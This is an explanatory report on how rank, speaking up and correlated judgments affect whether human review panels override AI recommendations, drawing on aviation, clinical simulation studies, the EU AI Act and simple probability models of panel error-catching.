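# How rank and speaking up affect whether human review panels override AI decisions

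## What an oversight panel is and how it overrides an AI output

An oversight panel is a group of two or more people who review the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and can accept, change or reject it. The members may meet in one room or review the case one after another. They override the AI when their final decision differs from its recommendation. Organisations use several reviewers because they expect at least one to notice an error and the panel to then stop it. Noticing an error takes skill and attention, but stopping it also depends on how people of unequal standing talk to each other. Researchers have studied this for decades in cockpits and hospitals, mostly with no AI present.

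Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort patients who have small spots on the lung. For one patient, the system recommends a repeat scan in a year and no biopsy. Three doctors review the recommendation. The head of department looks at the images and says she agrees. The second doctor nods. The third, a trainee, is next to speak. He thinks the recommendation is wrong because the spot looks larger than it did on an old scan from another hospital, which the AI system never received.

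If he tells the others, he uses voice, which means raising a doubt, concern or contrary view with someone who can act on it. Hospital researchers usually call this speaking up. The definition in *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version*, a paper on a questionnaire for healthcare staff, includes questions as well as opinions, so "has anyone seen the older scan?" would count. If he keeps the doubt to himself, that is silence. He might also hear the head of department agree, conclude that she must have seen something he missed, and adopt her view. That is deference, which means adopting another person's judgment because of their rank or presumed expertise. Silence and deference look the same to the others, but a trainee who has deferred no longer has a doubt to share if someone asks.

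Voicing a concern does not always change what the panel does. When it does, this is called uptake. The trainee's chances of uptake may be worse than in an ordinary meeting, because the AI's output agrees with the head of department's view and against his. This report calls that situation AI endorsement.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a research seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025), says effective oversight depends on four things: access to the relevant facts, the power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A single reviewer can have all four, but on a panel they may be split between members. In the lung case, the trainee has the decisive fact and the head of department has most of the power, so the fact can affect the decision only if the trainee speaks up. The position paper *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and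 AI oversight* argues that theories of oversight have paid little attention to this split. It says they assume one human "in the loop", although hierarchical teams often make the high-stakes decisions.

### Who can override, and who needs persuading

Some panels talk until they agree. In hospital cancer meetings, for example, specialists from several disciplines discuss each patient's treatment. Only the group can override the AI in such a panel, so a member who doubts the AI's output has to persuade enough colleagues to shift the consensus. How many is enough depends on custom, and often on the chair. *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*, an observational study, leaves open how the chair's standing affects what is contributed by other members of the same discipline and by nurses, who have traditionally had lower status in these teams.

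In other panels, such as those in breast screening programmes, two reviewers judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, a further review by one or more people. A single reviewer who disagrees with the AI can therefore trigger another review without persuading anyone. Whoever arbitrates then decides whether to override the AI, so the reviewer's reasons have to reach them, in writing or in person. If both reviewers accept a wrong output, the case never goes to arbitration.

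In a third arrangement a junior reviewer works through the case and a superior must approve the result. The superior can override the AI alone. The junior cannot, and has to persuade one particular person who may also control their prospects at work. Where only departures from the AI need a signature, agreeing with it is also less trouble than disagreeing. Organisations have ordinary reasons for working like this: 

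 *'Team-in-the-loop'* (2023), a paper on AI in public-sector teams, lists coordination, the pooling of professional expertise and the ability to hold staff accountable.

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, treats sequential and parallel review as versions of the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks a critical decision. According to the EDPS, sequential review provides accountability and time for reflection, while parallel review provides independence because the first judgment cannot influence the second.

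### Where the authority gradient and psychological safety come from

The authority gradient is the difference in power or standing between team members, which affects how easily they can challenge one another. The idea comes from aviation. On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 spent about an hour near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing gear fault, then ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb. Ten people died, including the flight engineer, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summary, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, N8082U*.

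The full accident report, which the US aviation regulator has put online (FAA, 2022), refers to crew members' advisories about the fuel. It also lists as a contributing cause that the other two crew members either failed to grasp how critical the fuel state was or failed to "successfully communicate their concern to the captain". The investigators did not choose between those two explanations. Crew members did mention the fuel, however, so the crash is at least partly a case of people speaking up without being heeded.

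The NTSB then recommended that airlines teach "flight deck resource management". The FAA's record of the recommendation mentions participative management for captains and assertiveness training, so the training covered both listening and speaking up. *The Tenerife moment in health professions' education* traces this training to an earlier disaster, the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, where a first officer doubted the take-off clearance and a flight engineer raised a question and then backed down. According to the study of cancer meetings, the concept reached medicine through *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine's report on patient safety.

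A research review covered by the Flight Safety Foundation defines the "cockpit gradient" as the relative status, as well as authority, of captain and first officer. It lists their relative expertise as a separate factor, but people easily confuse status with expertise. *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* (Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues, 1998) found that inexperienced pilots expected a captain to be more skilled than another crew member even when the two were described in identical terms. A junior reviewer may likewise defer to a senior one, assuming from title alone that the senior reviewer has better judgment.

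Psychological safety is a shared belief that a team member can take an interpersonal risk, such as disagreeing, without being punished or humiliated. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School first applied the idea to teams in her research on work teams in the 1990s. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), she named oppressive social hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative as barriers to raising safety concerns.

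Differences in rank and how safe people feel speaking up can vary separately. A head of department may far outrank her trainees and still be known for thanking those who contradict her, while three reviewers of the same grade may have learned to expect ridicule from each other.

### Fear, self-doubt and futility

In *Low on the Totem Pole*, the physician Robert Wachter (2005) discusses a medical student who watched a team member insert a urinary catheter in an operating room without the usual sterile preparation. The student was new, assumed that practice might differ for children, and told nobody. Three days after the operation, the patient had a fever and a urine infection, and the student described on the ward round what he had seen. Neither of the two senior doctors who responded thanked him. One said he should not have raised it where families might overhear, and the other said he should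 have raised it at the time.

The student first stayed silent largely because he doubted that he had seen an error. Wachter thinks this is common among health workers who merely suspect a problem. They do not want the stigma of a false alarm, so they tell themselves that it is probably okay. The reception on the ward round could lead someone to stay silent out of fear instead, because it showed that speaking up can have bad consequences even for a person who turns out to have a point. This is one student's story and a commentator's reading of it, so it illustrates the two motives without showing how common either is.

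Reviewers who are confident in their judgment and expect no punishment may still stay silent because they believe that speaking up will change nothing. An example in the EDPS paper shows how an institution can make that belief reasonable. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The paper does not report that the group's members kept quiet.

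In practice, reviewers' motives for staying silent overlap. Fear of seeming incompetent, for example, which is one of Edmondson's barriers, combines fear with self-doubt. Distinguishing the motives still helps because they call for different responses. A promise that nobody will suffer for speaking up helps a frightened reviewer, but it doesn't give an unsure reviewer a reason to trust their own reading of a scan or give a resigned reviewer more influence.

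Silence also removes the benefit of adding reviewers. *Speaking up* (Srivastava, 2013) recounts how two physicians realised after a patient's death that they had both doubted he was fit for surgery, but neither had told the other.

### Why law and policy call for several reviewers

The EDPS expects the four-eyes principle, which adds a second reviewer, to catch occasional mistakes, dilute individual biases and strengthen accountability. It also reports a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust of overseers into institutions, partly through collective decisions, with the caution that such decisions do not guarantee greater competence. These benefits are largest when the reviewers' errors are unrelated, but two people who see the same AI output before judging may be swayed in the same direction.

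Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee any high-risk AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these fields can lead to someone being detained.

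The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Recital 73*, part of the Act's preamble, attributes the rule to the serious consequences of an incorrect match. It adds that the two reviewers may come from the same organisation, that one may be the system's operator, and that separate entries in an automatic log can be enough. The reviewers therefore need never speak to each other. With exactly two reviewers, either can block the match by refusing to confirm it, without having to persuade the other. On paper, this puts a junior reviewer in a strong position. But the rule does not regulate the difference in rank between the two, or stop the organisation from asking a third person to confirm.

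The rule does not apply yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the start to December 2, 2027 for this category of high-risk system. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Systems already in use by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes.

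Whether human review delivers what lawmakers expect of it is the subject of the EDPS paper, which appeared in September 2025. It disputes twelve common assumptions:

- On the technology, it questions whether systems will stay within the conditions their designers foresaw, and whether they will hand control to a person when a case is unusual.
- On people and technology together, it questions whether automation leaves human judgment unaffected, whether a decision stops being automated once a person supervises it, and whether reviewers really have the authority to decide and workable means to override. It also doubts that combining human and machine works better as a rule, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system.
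- On the reviewers themselves, it questions whether they know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role.

Much of the EDPS's evidence consists of individual cases, though it also cites experiments. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. The EDPS also observes that a reviewer may decline to override a system for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right. Its analysis mostly concerns a single operator using an AI system. None of the twelve assumptions is about how one reviewer behaves in front of another, although the EDPS does discuss adding a second reviewer as one remedy.

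### Correct and mistaken overrides

An override is correct only when the AI's output was wrong and the panel's replacement is right. The trainee in the lung case could be wrong, because the older scan may have used different settings that made the spot look smaller than it was. If he speaks up and his colleagues listen, voice and uptake have both worked, but the patient has a needle put into a lung unnecessarily and the AI's recommendation would have been better.

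| | Panel accepts the output | Panel overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is right | Correct acceptance | Mistaken override (under-reliance) |
| AI output is wrong | Mistaken acceptance (over-reliance) | Correct override, if the replacement is right |

A high override rate therefore does not prove that oversight is good. Two panels might each override one output in ten, with one rejecting only errors and the other rejecting only sound advice. Low rates are just as hard to interpret. The EDPS cites an audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats the figure as a reason to ask whether officers were exercising their own judgment, but careful officers with an accurate tool could produce the same figure as inattentive officers with a poor one.

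A better test is whether reviewers accept good outputs more often than bad ones. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that comes close to this test. It involved 1,400 professionals in experiments on hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, so overriding more often in the same way would not have made the decisions fairer.

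Encouraging dissent can increase both kinds of override, and the balance between them depends on how often the AI errs and how well reviewers recognise its errors. Langer and colleagues accordingly include the detection and overriding of erroneous outputs among their measures of effective oversight. Those can only be counted if someone finds out which outputs were wrong. A biopsy or later scan will often show whether the AI was right about a spot on the lung. When a panel rejects a loan that the AI would have approved, the lender may never learn which was right, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay it.

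## A simple model of how a reviewer's doubt becomes an override

A panel corrects an AI error only if someone notices it, tells the others and gets them to act. Multiplying the probabilities of these three steps shows how much of the benefit of extra reviewers remains, and when one reviewer with full authority would do better. The worked examples use invented numbers.

### Notice, voice and uptake

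This model covers only cases in which the AI is wrong. Let d be the probability that a reviewer notices the error, v the probability that a reviewer who has noticed it says so, and u the probability that the panel then acts on the objection. A reviewer on a panel stops an error with probability dvu. A lone reviewer who can override the AI without asking anyone only has to notice the error, and so stops it with probability d.

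Now suppose that n reviewers act independently and that one accepted objection is enough to override the AI. Each reviewer fails to stop the error with probability 1 − dvu, and all of them fail with probability (1 − dvu)^n. The panel therefore catches the error with probability

1 − (1 − dvu)^n

Suppose a panel has three members and each notices half of the errors (d = 0.5). If members voiced every doubt and the panel acted on every one, it would catch 87.5% of errors, compared with 50% for the lone reviewer. If members voice only 40% of their doubts (v = 0.4) and the panel acts on half of those it hears (u = 0.5), then vu = 0.2 and each member has a 10% chance of stopping an error. This quiet panel catches 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of errors, about half as many as the lone reviewer. An outspoken panel, with v and u both at 0.9 and vu at 0.81, catches 79%.

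The three-person panel beats the lone reviewer only when vu exceeds about 0.41, for instance when members voice about 64% of their doubts and the panel acts on about 64% of those. A panel of two needs a vu of about 0.59, and a panel of five about 0.26. The threshold also rises with the reviewers' skill. Three people who each notice 90% of errors need a vu of about 0.60 to beat one of them working alone, because one such reviewer misses few errors that the others could catch.

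Better training in spotting errors would not be enough to fix the quiet panel, which would catch only 49% of errors even if all three members noticed every one. Adding similar members helps slowly, since a quiet panel needs seven members to catch more errors than the lone reviewer.

The formula gives each objection its own separate chance of uptake, so it overestimates how often a panel corrects errors when one superior makes the decision. If a head of department would reject any objection in half of all cases, no matter who raised it, the panel can never correct more than half of the errors. The formula can also underestimate, because two people who independently raise the same doubt may persuade a chair who would have dismissed either of them alone.

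### What mistaken objections cost

Reviewers also doubt outputs that are right. Suppose the AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and each reviewer wrongly doubts 5% of those 950. The lone reviewer catches 25 of the 50 errors and makes about 48 mistaken overrides. In the outspoken panel, each member has a 0.05 × 0.81 chance of doubting a given correct output and having that doubt prevail. With three members, the panel catches 39 errors and makes about 111 mistaken overrides.

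Whether catching 14 more errors justifies 63 more mistaken overrides depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The last two columns of the table count a mistaken override as one unit of harm and a missed error as either two units or ten, and are calculated from unrounded numbers.

| Arrangement | Errors caught, of 50 | Mistaken overrides, of 950 | Total cost if a missed error costs 2 | Total cost if a missed error costs 10 |
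|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with no review | 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Lone reviewer | 25 | 48 | 98 | 298 |
| Quiet panel (vu = 0.2) | 14 | 28 | 101 | 393 |
| Outspoken panel (vu = 0.81) | 39 | 111 | 132 | 216 |

With these numbers, the outspoken panel is the best choice if a missed error does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a mistaken override. Between 1.9 and 4.4 the lone reviewer is best, and below 1.9 it is best to accept every output. The quiet panel is never the best choice, even if salaries are ignored. A missed lung cancer probably does far more harm than four needless biopsies. Inviting a weak applicant to an interview may do less harm than turning a good one away.

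The calculation assumes that colleagues cannot tell a sound objection from a mistaken one, but much of the value of discussion comes from making that distinction. Suppose the outspoken panel still acts on 90% of sound objections but on only 30% of mistaken ones. It still catches 39 errors, and its mistaken overrides fall from 111 to 38, so it does better than the lone reviewer on both measures.

### When silence is reasonable

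The model so far treats silence as a doubt lost before it can lead to an override. A reviewer may also stay silent because the evidence, as far as they can judge, is against them.

In the earlier example, the case is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone judges it. An AI that is right 75% of the time rates it safe, and so does a senior doctor who is right 80% of the time. A junior doctor, also right 80% of the time, thinks it is dangerous. If each of them is as accurate on safe cases as on dangerous ones, the AI's rating is three times as likely when the case is safe as when it is dangerous, so it moves the odds to 3 to 1 for safe. If the senior doctor judged independently, her opinion multiplies those odds by four, to 12 to 1. The junior doctor's own observation divides them by four, back to 3 to 1 for safe, so he should conclude that he is probably wrong.

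If the senior merely copied the AI, her agreement adds no evidence. Combining the AI's 3 to 1 odds for safe with the junior's 4 to 1 odds for danger then gives 4 to 3 odds for danger, so the same statements now support the opposite conclusion. The junior often can't tell whether she copied, but he can calculate that danger is the better bet if he thinks there is more than about a 62% chance that she did.

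The junior's observation can still help the panel even if he doubts his own conclusion. With an independent senior, the panel would put the chance of danger at 1 in 13 (8%) without the junior's observation and 1 in 4 with it. A panel that considers a missed danger, say, five times as bad as a false alarm should override the AI at 1 in 4 but not at 1 in 13. The junior can sensibly say "it's probably fine, but I saw something", and his colleagues lose useful information if he thinks only firm disagreement is worth mentioning.

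Silence can be rational even when reviewers cannot see each other's answers. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that members of a group sometimes have reason to vote against their own evidence, even when they all want the same correct outcome, because a vote matters only when it changes the result. Suppose three reviewers, each right 80% of the time, judge a case separately with no AI involved, and one objection blocks approval. A reviewer who sees danger knows that her objection changes the result only if the other two approve. If they report what they see, their two opinions outweigh hers, and the odds are 4 to 1 that the case is safe. A reviewer who minds both mistakes equally would therefore approve. If all three reason this way, the panel approves every case, whatever its members see.

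### Information cascades

The junior's reasoning matters more when reviewers speak in turn, because each reviewer who stays silent misleads the next. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe an informational cascade as a situation where a person's best choice, after seeing what earlier people did, is to follow them regardless of his or her own information.

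In their simplest example, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private signal, equal in quality to everyone else's, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. The first person follows her signal. The second can infer her signal from her choice, so he makes the same choice if his own signal agrees and tosses a coin if it does not. If the first two make the same choice, a third person with a contrary signal should still copy them. The fourth person therefore learns nothing about the third person's signal from her choice, so he and everyone after him are in the same position as she was.

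If each signal is right 80% of the time, their formula gives a 14% chance that a long line of people settles on the wrong answer. Adding more people does not lower that chance, because nobody adds information once the cascade has started. Nine people who voted without seeing each other's choices would reach a wrong majority about 2% of the time.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a starker example, in which 100 people choose between two restaurants. Beforehand, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people have private signals in favour of B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and picks A. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, so she relies on the 51% and also chooses A. The third learns nothing from her choice, and all 100 end up in A. Had the second person followed her own signal, the third would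 have had two signals for B against one for A, and so would have chosen B. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the people behind her a "herd externality". Similarly, a reviewer who reasonably goes along with earlier reviewers leaves the next one worse informed.

Cascades form in both models without fear or a wish to conform, so promising that nobody will suffer for disagreeing would not end one. In the models, each person makes a separate choice and lives with the result, whereas an oversight panel makes one decision together. Panel members can also talk. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier choices with people who see the signals behind those choices. When signals are visible, evidence against the popular choice accumulates even if nobody has yet acted on it, and eventually there is enough to change what people do. A chair gets closer to this by asking members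 what they saw than by asking whether they agree.

Speaking order matters for the same reason. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, if the most accurate person decides first, everyone else follows, so it may be better to go in reverse order of accuracy. In the safe-or-dangerous case, a junior who speaks straight after the AI puts the odds at 4 to 3 in favour of danger and has good reason to say so. The senior may still accept the AI's output, but she will know that the chance of danger is 25%. If she speaks first, the junior may say nothing, and she will go on believing that the chance is 8%.

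Reviewers also have to guess which panel members are accurate. Milanovich and colleagues found that inexperienced pilots inferred skill from the title of captain, so a cascade could easily start with reviewers following someone who is senior but not especially accurate.

But cascades are fragile because they rest on what only the first few people knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that new public evidence can break a cascade even if it is slightly weaker than one person's private signal. If the trainee in the lung case puts the older scan on the screen, the head of department can measure the spot herself, and he may not have to win an argument with her.

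### Condorcet's jury theorem and panels that need a majority

Many panels require more than one objection to override an AI decision. If two of three members must object, the chance of an override can be calculated as it would be for a jury voting by majority. The French mathematician Condorcet studied this problem in a 1785 essay, at first to make it less likely that a court would condemn an innocent person. *Truth and Probability* (1998), a law review article, quotes in translation his central observation that adding voters makes the decision more likely to be right if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and less likely if each is more likely to be wrong.

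The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern version of Condorcet's theorem. If voters are right independently of each other, each with the same probability above one half, the chance of a correct majority rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. This is the strongest theoretical argument for adding reviewers, but in the 1,000-case example its condition fails on the 50 cases where the AI is wrong. A reviewer is right only half of the time on those cases, and any silence pushes the figure below half. Each reviewer is still right about 93% of the time overall, but almost all of that accuracy comes from accepting correct outputs.

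Suppose two of three members must object to override an output, everyone votes according to what they see, and silence counts as acceptance. If members voice all their doubts, the panel catches 25 errors, the same as the lone reviewer, but makes only about 7 mistaken overrides instead of 48, because two people seldom make the same unfounded objection if their mistakes are independent. The catch rate falls quickly when members stay silent. If members voice 90% of their doubts, a panel of three catches 43% of errors and a panel of nine catches 38%, so enlarging the panel lowers the catch rate. If three members voice half of their doubts, they catch 16%. A panel that always acts on a single objection would catch 58% at the same level of silence.

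Differences in skill can also undermine the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding less competent voters lowers the group's average competence but also makes it easier for a majority to cancel out individual errors, and either effect can be larger. Condorcet preferred smaller assemblies for societies with unequal education. If one objection is enough to override the AI, adding a less competent but independent reviewer cannot reduce the number of errors caught, but will add mistaken overrides.

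### When reviewers miss the same errors

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because the reviewers all see the same AI output and usually the same evidence. Seeing the output first may only lower d, which also hurts a lone reviewer. But if it leads everyone to miss the same errors, the panel loses its advantage over a lone reviewer.

Suppose half of the AI's errors are so obvious that every reviewer notices them and the other half are so well hidden that nobody does. Each reviewer still notices 50% of errors, and a lone reviewer still catches 50%. But the outspoken panel catches just under 50%, down from 79%, because its extra members notice the same errors as the first. If each reviewer instead notices 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, the panel catches 68%.

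Keeping reviewers apart does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who vote in secret may still make the same mistake because they share evidence, concepts or methods. In its more realistic version of the theorem, even an enormous group is only about as reliable as its evidence. A panel of any size that sees only the recent lung scan will tend to err when that scan is misleading.

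Researchers often represent this kind of dependence with an "opinion leader", whom each voter copies with some probability and otherwise ignores. The leader can be the AI or a senior reviewer who speaks first. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) converts the copying probability into a correlation between votes. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, and each voter copies with probability π, the correlation between any two votes is π². For example, the votes of two reviewers who each copy an equally accurate AI half the time would have a correlation of 0.25.

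Karge sets a limit on copying below which a large group can still count on reaching the right answer. For a choice between two options, with reviewers who are right 80% of the time when they think for themselves, the limit is 37.5%, or a correlation of about 0.14. This is because, when the AI is wrong, a reviewer votes correctly only by not copying it and then judging well, which has a probability of 0.8 × (1 − π), where π is the probability of copying. If π is above 0.375, this falls below one half, and most of a large group will almost always repeat the AI's error.

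Correlated errors also make unanimous mistakes far more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about 5 times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.2 this rises to about 5 in 10,000, and with 0.5 to about 1.5 in 100. Visible disagreement also becomes rarer. At least two advisers took each side on about 95% of questions when errors were independent, but on only 63% when the correlation was 0.5. A panel that sends only disputed cases to arbitration will therefore not send the cases where all its members make the same error. The simulated advisers were not people, but the same arithmetic applies to human panels.

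Shared mistakes can help a panel that acts on one objection. If all three members of the outspoken panel have mistaken doubts about the same 5% of good outputs, mistaken overrides fall from 111 to about 47 because the doubts overlap. How many objections a panel should require therefore depends on whether its reviewers tend to miss the same errors or raise the same false alarms. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examines the same question for groups of AI systems.

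### When each reviewer tries less hard

The model also holds d fixed as the panel grows, but people may look less carefully when they know that others are looking too. Experimenters have measured this loss in double checks. It is partly rational, because the same extra effort catches fewer additional errors on a panel. If a lone reviewer goes from noticing 50% of errors to noticing 60%, ten more errors in every hundred get caught. If one member of the outspoken panel makes the same improvement, the panel catches fewer than three more, because colleagues would have caught some of those errors anyway and a few of the new objections go unspoken or unheeded.

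The outspoken panel would still do better than a lone reviewer who notices half of the errors, unless its members' noticing rate fell from 50% to about 25%. The quiet panel does worse than the lone reviewer even when its members also notice half of the errors.

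## Experiments on challenging a senior colleague in simulated clinical care

The model uses invented figures for how often reviewers voice their doubts. Medical researchers have tried to measure this by having a senior clinician deliberately make a dangerous mistake in simulated care and watching what the junior staff do. These experiments involve no AI, but the juniors, much like the trainee in the lung case, have reason to think a decision is wrong, and the person behind it outranks them.

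### How researchers plant an error

In the standard design, junior doctors, nurses or students treat a simulated patient, often a computer-controlled mannequin. The senior doctor working with them is secretly part of the experiment, either an actor or a real colleague briefed by the researchers. At a set point, the senior gives a harmful order or leaves out an essential step. The researchers usually film the scene and score whether a junior objects, how soon and how forcefully. Afterwards they reveal the deception and often ask the juniors why they acted as they did.

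People are poor at predicting how they will behave in front of a superior, as a 1966 study of nurses showed. Many studies still ask people what they would do, which is cheaper than running a simulation. One questionnaire listed in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* describes a nurse who gives a drug to the wrong patient. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to ask the nurse to report it.

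### An overdose ordered by telephone

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues ran their experiment on real hospital wards. A stranger who said he was a doctor telephoned nurses and ordered more of an unfamiliar drug than the maximum dose on its label. Nearly all of them went to give it before an observer stopped them. According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, nurses who answered a questionnaire about the situation had not expected many to comply, and nor had several of the investigators.

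About half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. The others had not checked the label, so they did not notice the overdose and had no doubt to voice. Deference therefore explains only part of the result.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson ran a similar study, also on real wards, and far fewer nurses obeyed. This time the nurses knew the drug and what an overdose could do, so they could give the doctor a reason for objecting. They could also talk to colleagues before acting. According to JoVE, those conversations explain the drop, but the study changed both conditions at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Nurses' attitudes to doctors may also have changed in the eleven years between the studies.

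The two results are consistent if nurses obey when they cannot judge an order for themselves and have nobody to ask. An earlier version of the Simply Psychology article takes the difference as a sign that Hofling's result is unreliable, which seems too harsh because reliability concerns whether a study gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. A reviewer who sees an AI's risk score without the evidence behind it is in a similar position to the nurses in Hofling's 1966 study.

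### Silence in front of a familiar senior

*Äußern Assistenzärzte und Pflegekräfte sicherheitsrelevante Bedenken* (St.Pierre, Scholler and colleagues, 2012), a German simulator study, used 18 of the participants' own senior doctors rather than unfamiliar actors. An actor can show how juniors react to a title, but most reviewers know the people they disagree with. Each senior worked through three exercises with a group of colleagues, and then the researchers took the senior aside and explained what to get wrong in the fourth. These mistakes were presented to 41 junior doctors and 18 nurses, none of whom realised beforehand that the senior had instructions.

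The patient needed emergency bowel surgery and had a dangerously high level of potassium in his blood. While putting him to sleep, the senior made seven mistakes. Juniors could correct four of them without a word, for example by turning on the oxygen supply, but the other three required someone to speak. Two of those three were drug orders that could have killed the patient. One was for succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant that can raise potassium further, and the other was for metoprolol, which slows the heart, when the patient's blood pressure had already collapsed.

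The researchers told the senior to ignore hints and half-hearted remarks. If anyone stated the problem clearly, the senior was to thank them, correct the mistake and move on to the next one.

Participants noticed the three problems that required speaking up 66% of the time. When they noticed a problem, they said nothing in 72% of cases, hinted at it in 10%, raised it once and then dropped it in 7%, and stated it clearly enough to stop the senior colleague in 11%. Several participants who had seen a real patient need resuscitation after the same kind of drug error still raised no objection.

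In the model's terms, d is 0.66 and v is 0.28, and about 40% of the remarks were clear enough to work. With these figures, three independent reviewers would stop about a fifth of errors, while one reviewer who could act alone would stop 66%. Part of that gap comes from the script, which had the senior ignore hints. But even if the senior had acted on every remark, even the vague ones, the three reviewers would have stopped only 46%.

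St.Pierre and colleagues report that the patient received succinylcholine in 87.5% of cases and metoprolol in 98.3%. These percentages seem to count participants, since 98.3% is not a possible share of 18 teams. If so, about seven people clearly objected to succinylcholine and one to metoprolol. If the seven were on different teams, seven of the 18 teams (39%) avoided succinylcholine, which is much better than the 12.5% of participants who objected. Having extra team members made almost no difference with metoprolol, because only one person clearly objected to it.

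Participants could not say why they had kept quiet in 37% of cases. In 23%, they had been puzzled by the order but had not wanted to pursue it, and in 12%, they had trusted the senior without checking the order against their own knowledge. One said he had never seen this senior make a mistake. Only another 12% of the explanations were about authority itself, for example that the senior had given an order and that settled it. In 8%, participants thought senior doctors ignored the rules every day anyway.

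Few of these answers mention fear, although people may not like to admit to it in front of the senior concerned. St.Pierre and colleagues conclude that juniors often fail to speak up to seniors who would have welcomed a correction, because they trust those seniors so much. If so, a head of department who is kind and usually right may hear fewer doubts than she expects.

The study had no comparison group in which a colleague of equal rank made the same mistakes. Some of the silence may have come from a general reluctance to correct people, so the 72% does not measure the effect of rank alone.

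### Friendly manners and explicit invitations

If rank discourages objections, a senior might offset this by being more approachable. Sydor, Bould, Naik and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* with 49 anaesthesia residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) at two Canadian universities. An actor played a newly appointed senior anaesthetist whom the residents expected to work with soon. During a simulated operating room crisis, the senior told the resident to give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused it.

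The researchers randomly assigned the residents to one of two teams of actors, one formal and hierarchical and the other informal and friendly. They scored each challenge on a scale built around two ways of disagreeing, advocacy and inquiry. *How to disagree better*, an article on communication techniques, explains that advocacy points out a discrepancy, often starting with "I noticed", and inquiry asks for the reasoning behind a colleague's decision. Scores range from 1 for saying nothing to 6 for trying to take over, with hints and isolated questions in between.

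Most residents in both groups gave the blood, and the typical challenge was no stronger in the friendly team. Final-year residents challenged the order effectively, while second-year residents typically asked a single question or made one statement, without any discussion. Final-year residents know more medicine and are also closer in rank to the senior, so either could explain the difference.

The choice of error makes the result harder to interpret. Naik and Friedman (2015), replying to correspondence about the research, cite a letter to another journal that raised a "potential confounder" in the ethical dilemma. A resident who gives the blood may be obeying the senior, but may also believe that saving a life matters more than the refusal, an explanation that wouldn't apply to a wrong drug dose.

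*Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and colleagues, 2015) used a clinical error instead. The researchers randomised 34 trainees to work with a senior anaesthetist who was either strict and dismissive or open and inclusive. The senior then made clearly wrong decisions about a patient who could not breathe, giving each trainee four chances to object. The median of the trainees' best scores was 3.0 with the strict senior and 3.5 with the inclusive one. If the senior's manner made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% threshold.

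This is weak evidence that the senior's manner doesn't matter. With about 17 trainees in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly one standard deviation. The lowest score was 2.5 in the inclusive group and 1.0 in the strict group, so at least one trainee with the strict senior said nothing at any of the four chances to speak up. An inclusive manner may get the most timid people to ask a question without making many people forceful.

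A surgical experiment found a much larger effect. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014) used a keyhole surgery simulator to teach 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon told some students that their opinion was important and told others to do as he said and save their questions for next time. He later told each student to cut without burning first.

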